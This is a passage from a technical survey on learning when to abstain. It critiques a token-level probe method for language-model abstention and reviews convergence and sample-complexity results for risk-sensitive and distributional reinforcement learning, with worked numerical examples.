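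This is an upper limit on the gain, and the actual gain may be far below it. The limit is informative only if L is small. In their conference slides, Davidov and colleagues give the example of a model that is halving 24 and is about to write either "÷" or "×". V is 0.83 before that token, 0.95 after "÷" and 0.27 after "×", so the wrong symbol lowers V by 0.56. With a = 0.5, a bound that uses L = 0.56 is weaker than the obvious bound that no abstention can gain more than a.

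### Where the rule stops too soon

Suppose V is 0.4 and the next token will move it to 0.8 or 0 with equal chance. With an abstention reward of 0.5, the program abstains at once and gets 0.5. If it waited one token, it would continue if V rose to 0.8 and abstain if V fell to 0, for an average of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The program compares a, the reward for abstaining, with V, the value of going on and never abstaining. The optimal stopping equation instead compares a with the value of going on with the option to abstain later. That option can't lower the value of going on, so if tokens are free, going on is right whenever V is at least a. When V is below a, abstaining may be premature.

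The paper allows for this in its comparison with a program that checks V only once, just before token k:

J(every token) ≥ J(only at k) − E[ 1{abstained before k} × (V at k − a)₊ ].

J is the average reward, and the paper calls the last term the expected *recovery surplus*. It comes from responses on which the every-token program abstained but that would have risen back above a by position k. In the example, with the single check one token later, the surplus is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, which is the difference between 0.65 and 0.5.

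The surplus disappears if the single check comes before the first token, so checking at every token is never worse than deciding from the question alone. It also disappears if a response whose value has fallen below *a* can't be above *a* again at position *k*. Both conditions are in the slides, but the conclusion there that the dynamic rule "beats every fixed position" doesn't follow without them, and the example contradicts it.

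The example contradicts one part of the paper. Davidov and colleagues derive that any optimal policy must abstain exactly when the expected value after one more ordinary token, under that same policy, is below a. Their Appendix B.1 tries to show that the rule meets this condition. When the program abstains, the appendix sets the value after the next token to zero because the next action is abstention. But the condition concerns the value if the next action were an ordinary token. In the example that value is 0.65, which is above 0.5, so an optimal policy would continue, and the rule fails the condition. The results on dominance and on the size of the gain still stand because they don't depend on this step.

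One fix is to repeat the comparison. The program first computes the values that result from following the rule, then abstains only where continuing for one more token is worth less than a under those values. At the 0.4 point, continuing is now worth 0.65, so the program continues. In a task of limited length, repeating this enough times gives the best stopping rule for the given language model.

Lowering the threshold is not an adequate substitute. For example, two responses might both have V = 0.4, but one is about to move to 0.8 or 0, while the program will learn nothing more about the other before grading. The best policy waits on the first and abstains on the second, averaging (0.65 + 0.5)/2 = 0.575. With any threshold above 0.4, the program abstains on both and averages 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4 or slightly less, it continues with both and averages 0.525.

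### The missing price of tokens

If generating tokens carries no penalty, a program with access to the exact V has no reason to abstain early under the paper's objective. Once a response is complete except for its end marker, the exact V shows whether the answer is right. The program can therefore write every response up to that point and abstain only on the wrong ones. In the example, starting from V = 0.4, this gives an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, more than either 0.5 or 0.65.

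The practical reason to abstain early is to save computation, but the objective doesn't account for computation. If it included a penalty for each step, abstaining early could be optimal. In the example, waiting one step is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.15. With enough risk aversion, any penalty makes abstaining the better choice, because waiting and abstaining are both worth 0.5 under iterated CVaR at α = 0.5 or below.

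In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) do penalize each token. Their program can cut a chain of thought short and make the model answer immediately, and it earns 1 for a right answer minus λ for each token written. Stopping gives an answer here instead of a fallback, but the equation has the same form. They prove that stopping whenever the current answer is likely enough to be right can do arbitrarily worse than the best stopping rule, even with the best possible threshold and exact knowledge of that likelihood. This is because, as with the two responses at 0.4, two chains of thought can have the same chance of being right now but very different prospects if continued. In their tests on mathematics problems, the learned stopping policy shortened the reasoning by 20–60% with little loss of accuracy.

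*STARE* (2026), which concerns programs that answer questions about long videos, points out that two states with similar support for an answer may differ in how much effort the next piece of evidence takes to obtain and in what it might show. A designer who includes a penalty for that effort will also want to be able to change the penalty. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) trains a model to predict outcomes without reference to the penalty, then uses those predictions to fit the stopping decision.

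### What the optimality result assumes

Davidov and colleagues also prove that their rule is optimal among all policies that may abstain, if the original language model is already the best possible model that never abstains. The conference's lay summary of *Knowing When to Quit* calls the rule optimal "under idealized assumptions", which remove most of the problem.

The argument depends on the fact that a model's choice of token fully determines the next state, which is the old text plus that token. If a correct response to a question exists within the length limit, a perfect model can write it without error, so its value V is 1 from the first token to the last. If no correct response exists, V is 0 throughout. Since V never changes, waiting provides no new information, and the program abstains either before the first token or never. The jump from 0.4 to 0.8 or 0 cannot occur. The theorem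 does not cover real models, whose chances of answering correctly change as they write.

Randomness outside the model breaks the result even if the model is perfect. Suppose the program must call a search tool that finds the right document half the time. With the document, its chance of a right answer is 0.8, and without it the chance is zero. No policy can do better than 0.4 without abstaining, so the original policy is optimal in the required sense. Yet the rule abstains before the search and earns 0.5, while waiting for the search result before deciding whether to abstain would earn 0.65 on average. The same problem arises with a robot, a game with dice or a conversation with a person. A noisy grader would not cause it, because one can replace the grade of each finished text with its average.

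In a random environment, the option to abstain can also change which ordinary action is best. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0, and abstaining 0.5. One route succeeds 60% of the time and gives no warning of failure. Another leads to certain success or certain failure with equal chance, and the agent sees which before it has to commit. Without abstention, the best policy takes the first route, which is worth 0.6. Adding a stopping rule to that finished policy changes nothing, because 0.6 is more than the agent would get by abstaining. But an agent that takes the second route and abstains when it sees that it would fail earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent can find this policy if it learns its actions and abstentions together, through the optimal stopping equation.

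### Estimating the chance of a right answer

In practice the program has to estimate V, which Davidov and colleagues do with a *probe*, a small neural network that takes as input the language model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers the model computes internally at each token. Their method leaves the language model unchanged, unlike methods that use rewards to train the model to abstain.

1. The language model writes complete responses to a set of training questions, and a checker grades each one r = 1 or r = 0.
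2. The program records the hidden state at every token of every response.
3. The probe learns to predict the final grade from each hidden state. Every token in a response carries the same label, even those written before the mistake.

The training loss is the binary cross-entropy,

−r log V̂ − (1 − r) log(1 − V̂),

where V̂ is the probe's estimate. If a share p of the responses that pass through a given state end up right, the average loss is lowest at V̂ = p. A state from which 40 responses in 100 succeed therefore gets an estimate of 0.4. The paper proves that training recovers V exactly if the probe is able to represent it. The guarantee applies to responses from the same model on the same kinds of question.

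The probe predicts whether the final answer will be right. Davidov and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that checks intermediate answers, which a model may later change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

### Experiments on mathematics

The main tests used two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Without abstaining, Phi-3 solves 87% of GSM8K and Qwen solves 88%. Phi-3 solves 16% of OlympiadBench and Qwen solves 43%.

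Davidov and colleagues compared their rule with three other ways of deciding when to abstain. One was a similar probe that reads a single fixed token. Another asked the model whether it could answer the question correctly. The third fine-tuned the model to output an abstention signal. They applied each alternative before the first token and again at a fixed later position, token 20 on GSM8K and token 100 on OlympiadBench. The table shows selective accuracy on OlympiadBench at an abstention rate of 90%.

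| Model | No abstention | Best method before the first token | Best method at token 100 | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Checking at every token also gave the best selective accuracy at every other abstention rate, on both models and both sets of problems. On GSM8K at 70% abstention, it reached 97.5% for Phi-3 and 99.0% for Qwen, while the best fixed-position method reached 87.1% and 88.5%, about the same as never abstaining. The results are averages over five training runs of the probe, each with a different seed, so the reported spread doesn't show how much the results would vary with other questions.

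The differences in the table look smaller when counted in correct answers. Out of 100 Olympiad questions, Phi-3 with the new rule answers 10 and gets 6.4 right, compared with 3.4 for the best alternative. It would get 16 right if it answered all 100, so abstaining on 90 is an improvement only if each abstention is worth more than about 0.11 of a right answer. For Qwen, which gives up more correct answers, the threshold is about 0.38.

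The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, a probe applied to the finished response. On the questions it answers, the every-token program has checked the whole response, while the other methods used at most the first 100 tokens. Some of its advantage must come from the extra text. A probe applied at the end would use the same text, and the recovery surplus gives a reason to expect it to do at least as well on selective accuracy, though it would save no tokens.

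A program that decides from the question alone saves the entire response whenever it abstains. The program that decides at every token achieved 63–86% of that saving at an abstention rate of 10%, and 92–95% at a rate of 90%. At the lower rate it stopped, on average, before the halfway point of the response, and at the higher rate within the first 15%.

The probe also transferred between datasets. When Davidov and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and tested it on OlympiadBench, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on OlympiadBench. Performance dropped slightly more in the other direction. The probe still beat every alternative in both directions, which suggests that it learned more than the surface features of one dataset.

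### Calibration

These results depend only on how the probe ranks responses. To reach a chosen abstention rate, Davidov and colleagues set the threshold on held-out questions, and the rate on new questions was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Squaring every estimate would shift the threshold accordingly, so the program would abstain on the same responses. Random errors matter because they change the ranking. Noise as large as the natural spread of the estimates lowered selective accuracy by 1–2% on GSM8K, and noise twice as large lowered it by 7–9%. The losses were greater on OlympiadBench.

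A designer who knows what the fallback is worth needs calibrated estimates of success, not just a correct ranking. With a = 0.5, the program should abstain when the true chance of success falls below 50%, so an estimate of 0.5 has to correspond to a 50% chance. The paper finds some miscalibration in all its settings. Checking at every token could make this worse, because a program that stops at the first low estimate will tend to stop where the probe underestimates the chance of success.

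To measure average reward, Davidov and colleagues therefore had to work out which abstention reward each threshold really stood for. They used *isotonic regression*, which fits the best curve that never decreases, to convert the probe's estimates into observed rates of success. For each threshold they fitted a separate curve to the responses that the program had abandoned there. They then took the corrected value of the threshold as a and calculated

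J = (1 − abstention rate) × selective accuracy + abstention rate × a.

By this measure the rule beat the original model and all the alternatives, in line with the theory. The test is easy to pass, however, because the rule beats the original model whenever a is higher than the success rate of the abandoned responses, and nearly any threshold on a useful ranking will satisfy that. The calculation also can't show whether the rule stops too early, because it doesn't compare the rule with the best stopping policy.

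### Graded outcomes

A further experiment tested for toxicity instead of correctness. Qwen completed 500 test sentences from a collection designed to provoke toxic text, and another language model labelled each result as toxic or not. Abstaining produced a fixed safe refusal. The every-token rule eliminated toxic completions at an abstention rate of 30%, while the best alternative required 60%. The experiment was small, and its results depend on the accuracy of the labelling model.

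Toxicity, like correctness, is a binary outcome here, so the mean that the probe estimates determines the whole return distribution. A designer who wants to apply CVaR to the final reward therefore doesn't need a new probe and only has to raise the threshold on V from a to 1 − α(1 − a). For a = 0.5 and α = 0.1, this means abstaining when V is below 0.95.

With graded outcomes, the mean is no longer enough for a cautious agent to decide whether to abstain. Suppose one essay is certain to score 0.6, while another will score 1 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. Both have a value of 0.6, which exceeds a = 0.5, so the program finishes both. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the first essay is still 0.6, but that of the second is 0.2, so a cautious agent would abandon the second. Davidov and colleagues propose training the probe with squared error for graded rewards, and prove that this also recovers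 the mean. To tell the two essays apart, the probe would have to output a distribution, as QR-DQN and C51 do.

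## What is proved about convergence

The optimal stopping equation defines the best time to abstain, but an agent has to approximate its solution through repeated updates on limited data. Some theorems show that repeating an exact update converges to a single answer. Others show that learning from random samples eventually reaches that answer, and a few bound the number of samples needed or the reward lost during learning. Nearly all of them apply to small problems, where the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action.

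### Evaluating a fixed policy

In the simplest case the policy never changes, and the agent only has to learn its return distribution. Dabney and colleagues build on a theorem from the paper that introduced C51, which shows that the distributional Bellman update is a contraction by the factor γ. The distance is the p-Wasserstein distance,

W_p(U, Y) = ( ∫₀¹ |F_U⁻¹(ω) − F_Y⁻¹(ω)|^p dω )^(1/p),

which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. For a whole table, the relevant distance is the largest one at any state and action. The theorem holds for every p of at least 1, as long as γ is below 1 and the returns have finite moments.

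The idea of the proof is to pair the quantiles of two estimates of the later return, using the same reward and next state for both. Adding the same reward to both leaves each gap unchanged, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Mixing over the possible next states cannot produce a distance larger than the largest one among those states. For example, if one estimate of the gamble is a certain gain of 10 and another is a certain loss of 50, the distance between them is 60. One step earlier, with a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9, the estimates are 8 and −46, a distance of 54. With this γ, less than 1% of the initial distance remains after 44 updates.

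This distance bounds the error in some of the quantities an abstaining agent needs. CVaR averages the quantiles below α, so an error of W₁ in the distribution changes CVaR by at most W₁/α. The probability of error has no such general bound. If a return below 0 counts as failure, shifting every return from 0 to −0.001 raises the probability of error from 0% to 100%, even though the distance between the two distributions is only 0.001. The designer can avoid this by setting the failure level inside a gap between good and bad returns. If the true returns are 10 and −50 and the failure level is −20, probability has to move at least 30 units to cross that level, so the error in the estimated probability is at most W₁/30.

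C51 and QR-DQN also project each updated distribution onto a limited form, which could undo the contraction. For C51, contraction can be proved in the Cramér distance, the square root of the area under the squared difference between two cumulative probability curves. Shrinking all returns by γ multiplies this distance by √γ. C51's projection then replaces each curve between neighbouring atoms with its average over that interval. Averaging two curves in the same way cannot increase the distance between them, so the combined update is a contraction by √γ, or about 0.95 when γ = 0.9. This proof covers the exact update for a fixed policy, whereas C51 itself takes small steps to reduce a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dabney and colleagues note that the Bellman update is at best a non-expansion in that divergence.

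For quantiles, Dabney and colleagues prove that the projected update is a contraction by a factor of γ in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest gap between two distributions at any quantile level. The projected update therefore has a single fixed point, and they conclude that its sample-based version converges to the same point. The proof assumes countable states and actions, and the contraction property does not directly hold in the p-Wasserstein distance for finite p.

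When the agent learns from samples, minimising the Wasserstein distance to each one can produce the wrong return distribution, even though the exact update is a contraction in that distance. Suppose acting fails 5% of the time, the returns for success and failure differ by 60, and the agent sees one outcome at a time. If it predicts failure with probability q, its expected distance from the outcome is 60 × [0.95q + 0.05(1 − q)], which is lowest at q = 0. The agent would therefore learn that failure never happens. The quantile loss avoids this bias because its average over samples is lowest at the true quantile.

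Even then, the fixed point need not be the true distribution, or even the closest distribution with the same number of quantiles. Suppose a task has three steps, each with a 6% chance of a failure that ends the task with a loss of 50, and finishing gains 10. Without discounting, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.94³, or 16.9%. Five quantiles could roughly represent this by placing the lowest, at level 10%, on −50. But the learner works backwards from the last step, where the chance of failure is only 6%, so the projection puts all five quantiles at 10. The same happens at each earlier step, so at the start the agent estimates no risk and a mean of 10. The true mean is about −0.2, so with a fallback of 2 the agent acts when it should abstain.

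The contraction limits such errors to the largest error from projecting the true distribution once, divided by 1 − γ. But in ∞-Wasserstein distance, missing a loss of 50 counts as an error of 60, however rare the loss is. Adding quantiles helps only once they are spaced finely enough to represent the probability of failure at each step.

### Learning the best policy

When the agent also improves its policy, its estimated return distributions may never converge. If the exact update picks the next action with the highest mean, the means follow ordinary value iteration and converge. But two actions can have the same mean and very different distributions, as with a guaranteed 7 and the gamble with a 5% chance of losing 50, which both have a mean of 7. If the agent breaks the tie differently from one update to the next, the estimated probability of error in earlier states keeps changing while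 the mean stays at 7.

An agent that can abstain will inevitably face near-ties of this kind, because acting and abstaining are equally good at the error threshold. In the running example, a tiny difference between two estimates may then determine whether an earlier state leads to a guaranteed 2 or to a gamble that often fails.

Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore state their convergence results for the value of the objective instead of the distribution. Their distributional value iteration records past rewards through the stock. After n updates,

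best possible objective − current objective ≤ LγⁿD,

where D is the largest 1-Wasserstein distance between the starting estimates and the return distributions of the possible policies. L is the objective's *Lipschitz constant*, meaning the objective changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. For the expected shortfall used in CVaR, L = 1. With γ = 0.9 and D = 100, the gap after 100 updates is at most 0.003. In a task of limited length, the result is exact after as many updates as there are steps.

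The theorem needs two conditions besides a finite L. The objective must be indifferent to mixtures, as described earlier, and multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse its ranking of two distributions. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, then in some task an agent can know an optimal return distribution and still choose a suboptimal policy from it. It remains open whether a finite L is also necessary, and whether an optimal return distribution always exists in endless discounted tasks.

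Maximising the probability that the return is above zero shows what can go wrong without a finite L. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive nothing, and that it starts with the correct return distribution for finishing at once. Waiting one step and then finishing gives a discounted return of 0.9, which is still above zero, so this objective rates waiting as highly as finishing. The agent can therefore choose to wait at every update, which produces a policy that waits forever and never receives the reward. Maximising the mean avoids this because waiting lowers the return from 1 to 0.9. A designer who ranks policies by their probability of failure can face the same problem, since that objective also jumps at a threshold.

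### Risk-sensitive objectives

The value update in iterated CVaR is a contraction, as in ordinary Q-learning. If two value functions differ by at most d in every state, the CVaRs of the next state's value also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces the bound to γd. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) uses this to bound how much data an agent needs. Its algorithm draws the same number of next states from a simulator for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from their frequencies, and runs value iteration on the estimated model.

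For a task with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best value is at most of the order

SA / [α²(1 − γ)⁴ε²],

ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that in some tasks no algorithm can manage with fewer than about (1 − γα)SA / [α(1 − γ)⁴ε²]. The proof builds two nearly identical tasks with different best actions and calculates how many samples it takes to tell them apart. When α is at least γ, both bounds fall to SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²], the same as for the mean. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the formulas put the worst-case cost of caution at between 91 and 1,000 times as many samples as the mean requires. These ratios are rough because they leave out the constants.

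Deng and colleagues compare their result with earlier bounds by Du, Wang and Huang for agents that learn from whole episodes, where the required number of samples can grow like (1/α)^(H−1), with H the number of steps. The results aren't directly comparable, because Deng and colleagues assume access to a simulator, which makes a large difference. At α = 0.1, iterated CVaR can give full weight at each step to an outcome that happens a tenth of the time. After nine such steps, a state that the agent reaches once in a billion episodes can still determine the value of the task. A simulator can start directly from that state, while an agent in the real environment has to wait until it reaches it.

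If α is no larger than the smallest non-zero transition probability p_min, CVaR depends only on the worst possible next state. Deng and colleagues prove that about SA/p_min samples are then necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. ε and γ do not appear in this bound because the agent only needs to see every possible next state at least once.

Q-learning for the entropic measure converges even without discounting. The algorithm of Su and colleagues replaces the usual update with

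Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + η[1 − exp(−βz)],

where z is the difference between the new target and the old estimate. With β = 0.1, a target 10 above the estimate raises it by 0.63η, while a target 50 below lowers it by 147η. The update is not a contraction because there is no discount factor. The proof relies instead on the fact that higher estimates never lead to lower updated values, and that raising every estimate by the same amount raises the updated values by no more than that amount.

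"Learning When to Abstain with Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning" proves convergence with probability 1 under several conditions. Every policy must eventually end the task, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and z must stay within fixed limits. The limits matter because entropic values can be infinite. Suppose a task costs 1 per step and ends after each step with probability one half. The average total cost is 2, but the entropic value is minus infinity once β reaches log 2 (about 0.69), because the exponential weight on long runs then grows at least as fast as their probability falls.

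Su and colleagues extend the method to entropic value at risk by learning the values for a finite set of β and picking the best. The result is within any chosen margin of the optimum if the smallest β is below some threshold. They don't know whether this threshold can be determined without a model of the task, and they estimate it from sampled returns. In two small test problems, the learned value was close to the exact solution after about 20,000 samples.

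The guarantee for static spectral measures is weaker, because resetting the targets can stop improving the policy before it reaches the best one, as in the coin example. For fixed targets, Moghimi and Ku prove that after k + 1 updates the policy's risk-adjusted return from the start of the task is within φ(0)γ^(k+1)G_max of the best. G_max is the largest possible return and φ(0) is the weight on the worst outcome, which is 1/α for CVaR. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and G_max = 10, the gap after 100 updates is below 0.003.

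*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) fixes a problem in the original augmented-state method for static CVaR. That method gives the agent no reward along the way and counts the shortfall only at the end. Each update therefore multiplies the values in the table by γ and adds nothing. If the values start within fixed bounds, they all shrink to zero, and every action ends up with the same value. The original proof of convergence avoids this by allowing only a restricted class of unbounded starting values.

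Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent at each step for reducing its remaining target b:

new reward = max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0).

Each reward counts only as much as it reduces the agent's shortfall from its target. A reward of 4 counts as 4 when the agent is 10 short, but a reward of 10 counts as only 3 when it is 3 short. If the agent is already 5 past its target, losing 10 counts as −5. The discounted sum of these rewards equals the initial shortfall minus the final one, so maximising it leads to the same policy as minimising the final shortfall. The new update is a contraction by γ from any bounded starting values.

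In practice the algorithm rounds the target to a grid with spacing Δ. When every reward is zero or negative, Muni and colleagues prove that rounding changes the estimated CVaR by at most γΔ/[(1 − γ)α], and a similar argument covers rewards that are all zero or positive. Rounding in opposite directions gives lower and upper bounds on the best CVaR, and the designer can use the gap between them to judge how much accuracy is lost to the grid. With rewards of size at most 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes about 180,000 grid points for each state, though the actual error may be much smaller.

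They also prove that Q-learning converges to the solution of the rounded problem if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. One observed transition updates all the grid points, because the agent can calculate how the same reward would have changed any target. In a test where a robot crossed a grid with craters, Q-learning and value iteration agreed closely except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches to a longer, safer route and the two routes are therefore nearly tied.

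Convergence in the long run leaves open how much the agent loses while learning. Liang and Luo (2024), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, bound the regret of algorithms that learn return distributions and maximise the entropic measure. The algorithms are optimistic: they give little-tried actions a better return distribution than the data alone suggest, so the agent tries them until the evidence counts against them. Over K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of the order

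[(exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|] × H√(S²AK),

ignoring logarithms. Regret grows with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero. The first factor is the cost of risk sensitivity, and it approaches H as β goes to zero. With |β| = 0.1, it is 17 for 10 steps and about 220,000 for 100 steps.

Liang and Luo also prove a lower bound for positive β, which in their notation means an agent that seeks risk. The bound contains (exp(βH/6) − 1)/β, so some exponential growth is unavoidable for such agents. With 100 steps and β = 0.1, this factor is only 43, which leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. The result doesn't establish that exponential growth is unavoidable for cautious agents, the ones most relevant to abstention.

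| Problem | Main assumptions | Measured by | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, exact distributions (Dabney and colleagues) | γ below 1, finite moments | Largest p-Wasserstein distance | Contraction by γ to the true return distribution |
| Fixed policy, N quantiles (Dabney and colleagues) | Countable states and actions | Largest ∞-Wasserstein distance | Contraction by γ to an approximate distribution |
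| Best policy with a stock (Ávila Pires and colleagues) | Lipschitz objective, indifferent to mixtures and discounting | Value of the objective | Gap shrinks like γⁿ, though distributions may not settle |
| Iterated CVaR (Deng and colleagues) | Finite task, rewards from 0 to 1, simulator | Largest error in value | Contraction by γ, with upper and lower bounds on samples |
| Entropic measure, no discounting (Su and colleagues) | Every policy ends, bounded updates, all actions tried forever | Each table entry | Q-learning converges with probability 1 |
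| Static spectral risk (Moghimi and Ku) | Bounded, non-negative rewards | Value of the objective | Converges for fixed targets, and resetting them never makes it worse |
| Static CVaR (Muni and colleagues) | Bounded rewards, all of one sign for the grid bounds | Largest error in value | Contraction by γ, and Q-learning converges to the rounded problem's solution |
| Entropic regret (Liang and Luo) | Finite episodes, rewards from 0 to 1 | Regret | Grows like √K, with a factor exponential in the number of steps |

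### Neural networks

The learning guarantees in the table assume that updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. A neural network shares its weights between states, so correcting one estimate also changes others, and even a network with a single weight can diverge. Suppose a network estimates the value of one state as w and of the next state as 2w, while every true value is zero. If γ = 0.9 and training uses only the transition from the first state to the second, each update moves w towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The weight then grows without limit, although the same update would converge in a lookup table.

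Dabney and colleagues warn that a Bellman update restricted to what a network can represent may no longer be a contraction. Their theorem covers the restriction to N quantiles but not the restriction imposed by shared weights. Su and colleagues say that extending their guarantee to networks is challenging. The evidence for networks is therefore experimental and mixed. Prasad's audit found that longer training did not make QR-DQN's strongest predictions more reliable in Breakout. No convergence theorem covers such agents, so none rules out this result.

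One experiment by Moghimi and Ku is more encouraging and comes close to learned abstention. They trained three network agents to decide when to exercise a stock option, each maximising CVaR at a different level (α = 1, 0.6 or 0.2). At each level, the agent trained for it had the highest CVaR of the three. The agents with lower α also exercised the option sooner. These results may depend on the task being simple, since their results with the spacecraft were inconclusive.

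### What an abstention action changes

Most of the theorems above apply to tasks with abstention, although none is stated for them specifically. In the optimal stopping equation, abstaining gives a reward of a and moves to a final state where nothing more happens. Adding this action to a finite task with S states and A actions produces another finite task, with at most S + 1 states and A + 1 actions. Its rewards still have fixed bounds, and the next state still depends only on the current state and action. A theorem about all finite tasks therefore covers this one too, provided the new action doesn't violate the theorem's assumptions about rewards or about how tasks end.

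Deng and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but those in the running example range from −50 to 10. The designer can add 50 to each reward and divide by 60, but must do the same to the zero rewards after the task has ended. Otherwise the shift changes when it is best to stop. For example, suppose an agent can earn 1 per step for five steps, or abstain at once for 2. Subtracting 10 from the reward at each step it takes, to make all rewards negative as in Muni and colleagues' grid bounds, changes the totals from 5 and 2 to −45 and −8, so abstaining looks better. If the final state also gives a reward of −10 at every later step, every policy's discounted total falls by the same amount, and the original ranking returns.

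Large losses also increase the bound on the number of samples needed. In the running example, estimating a value to within 1 in the original units requires an accuracy of 1/60 in the rescaled task. The bound grows with the square of the range of rewards, so it rises about 7,000-fold if the possible loss rises from 50 to 5,000.

Su and colleagues require that every policy eventually ends the task. Adding an abstention action does not guarantee this, because a policy that never abstains may still loop forever. But if every policy already ended the task, that remains true once the action is added. The action also prevents the best entropic value from being minus infinity, because the agent can always stop after one step. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, with β = 1 and an abstention reward of −3, the best policy is to abstain at once, for a value of −3. The separate condition on the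 size of each update must still hold.

The same reasoning gives one guarantee that covers a learned return distribution, a risk-sensitive objective and learned abstention. Liang and Luo's bound already covers the first two, and adding abstention as an action extends it to the third. But this corollary applies only to finite episodes, the entropic risk measure and a known abstention reward, and the bound can be too large to be useful. In the running example, dividing the rewards by 60 requires multiplying β by 60 to keep the same preferences, so β rises from 0.032 to 1.92. With ten steps, the exponential factor in the bound is then about 114 million, compared with 10 for an agent that maximises the mean.

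### Where the argument fails

The convergence argument requires the agent to treat abstaining like any other action and choose by comparing values. A hard threshold on an estimated probability of error violates this requirement. In a single decision, this does little harm if the threshold comes from the rewards, because acting and abstaining have nearly the same value near the threshold. In the running example, an error of one percentage point in p lowers the value of the decision by at most 0.6. In a sequence of decisions, the estimate can depend on the agent's own later decisions, and learning may then never converge.

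Suppose each attempt at a task fails 10% of the time, succeeds 10% of the time, and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. The agent abstains if its estimated probability of error is above 15%. If it will abstain when it returns, the probability of error is 10%, so it should act now. If it will keep acting every time it returns, the probability of eventual error is 50%, so it should abstain, and therefore no fixed choice agrees with the rule. Starting from an estimate of 10%, exact updates make the estimate alternate between 18% and 10% forever, and more data does not help. The rule would be consistent if the agent acted on exactly 5 in 12 of its returns, since the probability of error would then be 15%, but a hard threshold cannot produce that behaviour.

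Comparing values causes no such conflict. With the rewards of the running example and no discounting, abstaining has a value of 2. Attempting once and then abstaining on return has a value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 + 0.8 × 2 = −2.4, so the agent abstains, and abstaining remains the best choice at every later update.

A limit on the total probability of failure causes a different problem, because it links decisions in separate states. Suppose an agent starts in one of two equally likely states. Acting fails 4% of the time in the first and 8% in the second, and the designer allows a total failure probability of 3%. Acting in both states gives 6%, and acting only in the first gives 2%. The best policy always acts in the first state and acts a quarter of the time in the second, which gives exactly 3%. This proportion depends on more than the second state, since the agent should always act there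 if the limit is 6%.

A designer can turn the limit into an extra penalty for each failure and adjust the penalty until the overall failure rate meets the limit. The theorems for finite tasks still apply for any fixed penalty. In this example, with the same rewards as before, an extra penalty just below 40 makes the agent act in both states, and one just above 40 makes it abstain in the second. A procedure that raises the penalty after too many failures and lowers it after too few will keep crossing 40. The average failure rate may approach 3% even though the policy never settles, so convergence for each fixed penalty does not imply convergence of the whole procedure.

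Su and colleagues and Muni and colleagues both rely on the assumption that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Missing feedback after an abstention can violate this assumption. Suppose the true probability of error in some state is 5%, but the agent's first attempt there fails. If it uses a running average, its estimate for acting is then −50. If it also always picks the action with the higher estimate, it will abstain in that state forever, even though acting is worth 7 on average.

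Random exploration satisfies the assumption in theory. But an agent that currently prefers to abstain in every state and acts only 1% of the time will get through ten steps in a row about once in 10²⁰ episodes, so it learns almost nothing about later states. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem because their simulator can start from any state. Liang and Luo's optimistic algorithms avoid it by continuing to act until there is enough evidence to stop. Each of those attempts can fail with real consequences, and the regret bound limits the total loss but doesn't prevent any single failure.

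## Learning where to abstain when mistakes are costly

Abstaining usually gives no feedback, so an agent may have to act to learn whether acting is safe, and a single attempt may cause a loss it can never recover. Liang and Luo's optimistic algorithms allow this risk, which is reasonable when the worst loss is small compared with what the agent can still earn. But a surgical robot can't make up for a fatal error by operating well afterwards.

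No algorithm can solve this problem without further assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a task called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't tell which is which. Abstaining lets it avoid the risk of permanent low reward, but an agent that always abstains never gets the high reward. Researchers have made the problem solvable by giving the agent feedback even when it abstains, assuming that similar inputs have similar rewards, using records of earlier decisions, or letting the agent ask a mentor.

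### When abstaining still gives feedback

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of K actions, called arms, each with a fixed but unknown mean reward. Yang, Jin and Tan (2024), in *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention*, let the agent decline an arm's reward when it picks the arm. The agent still sees what the reward would have been. One of their examples is a company that tries an advertising platform but pays a set price per sale instead of per click. The company learns how well the platform generates sales without the risk of paying for clicks that don't produce any.

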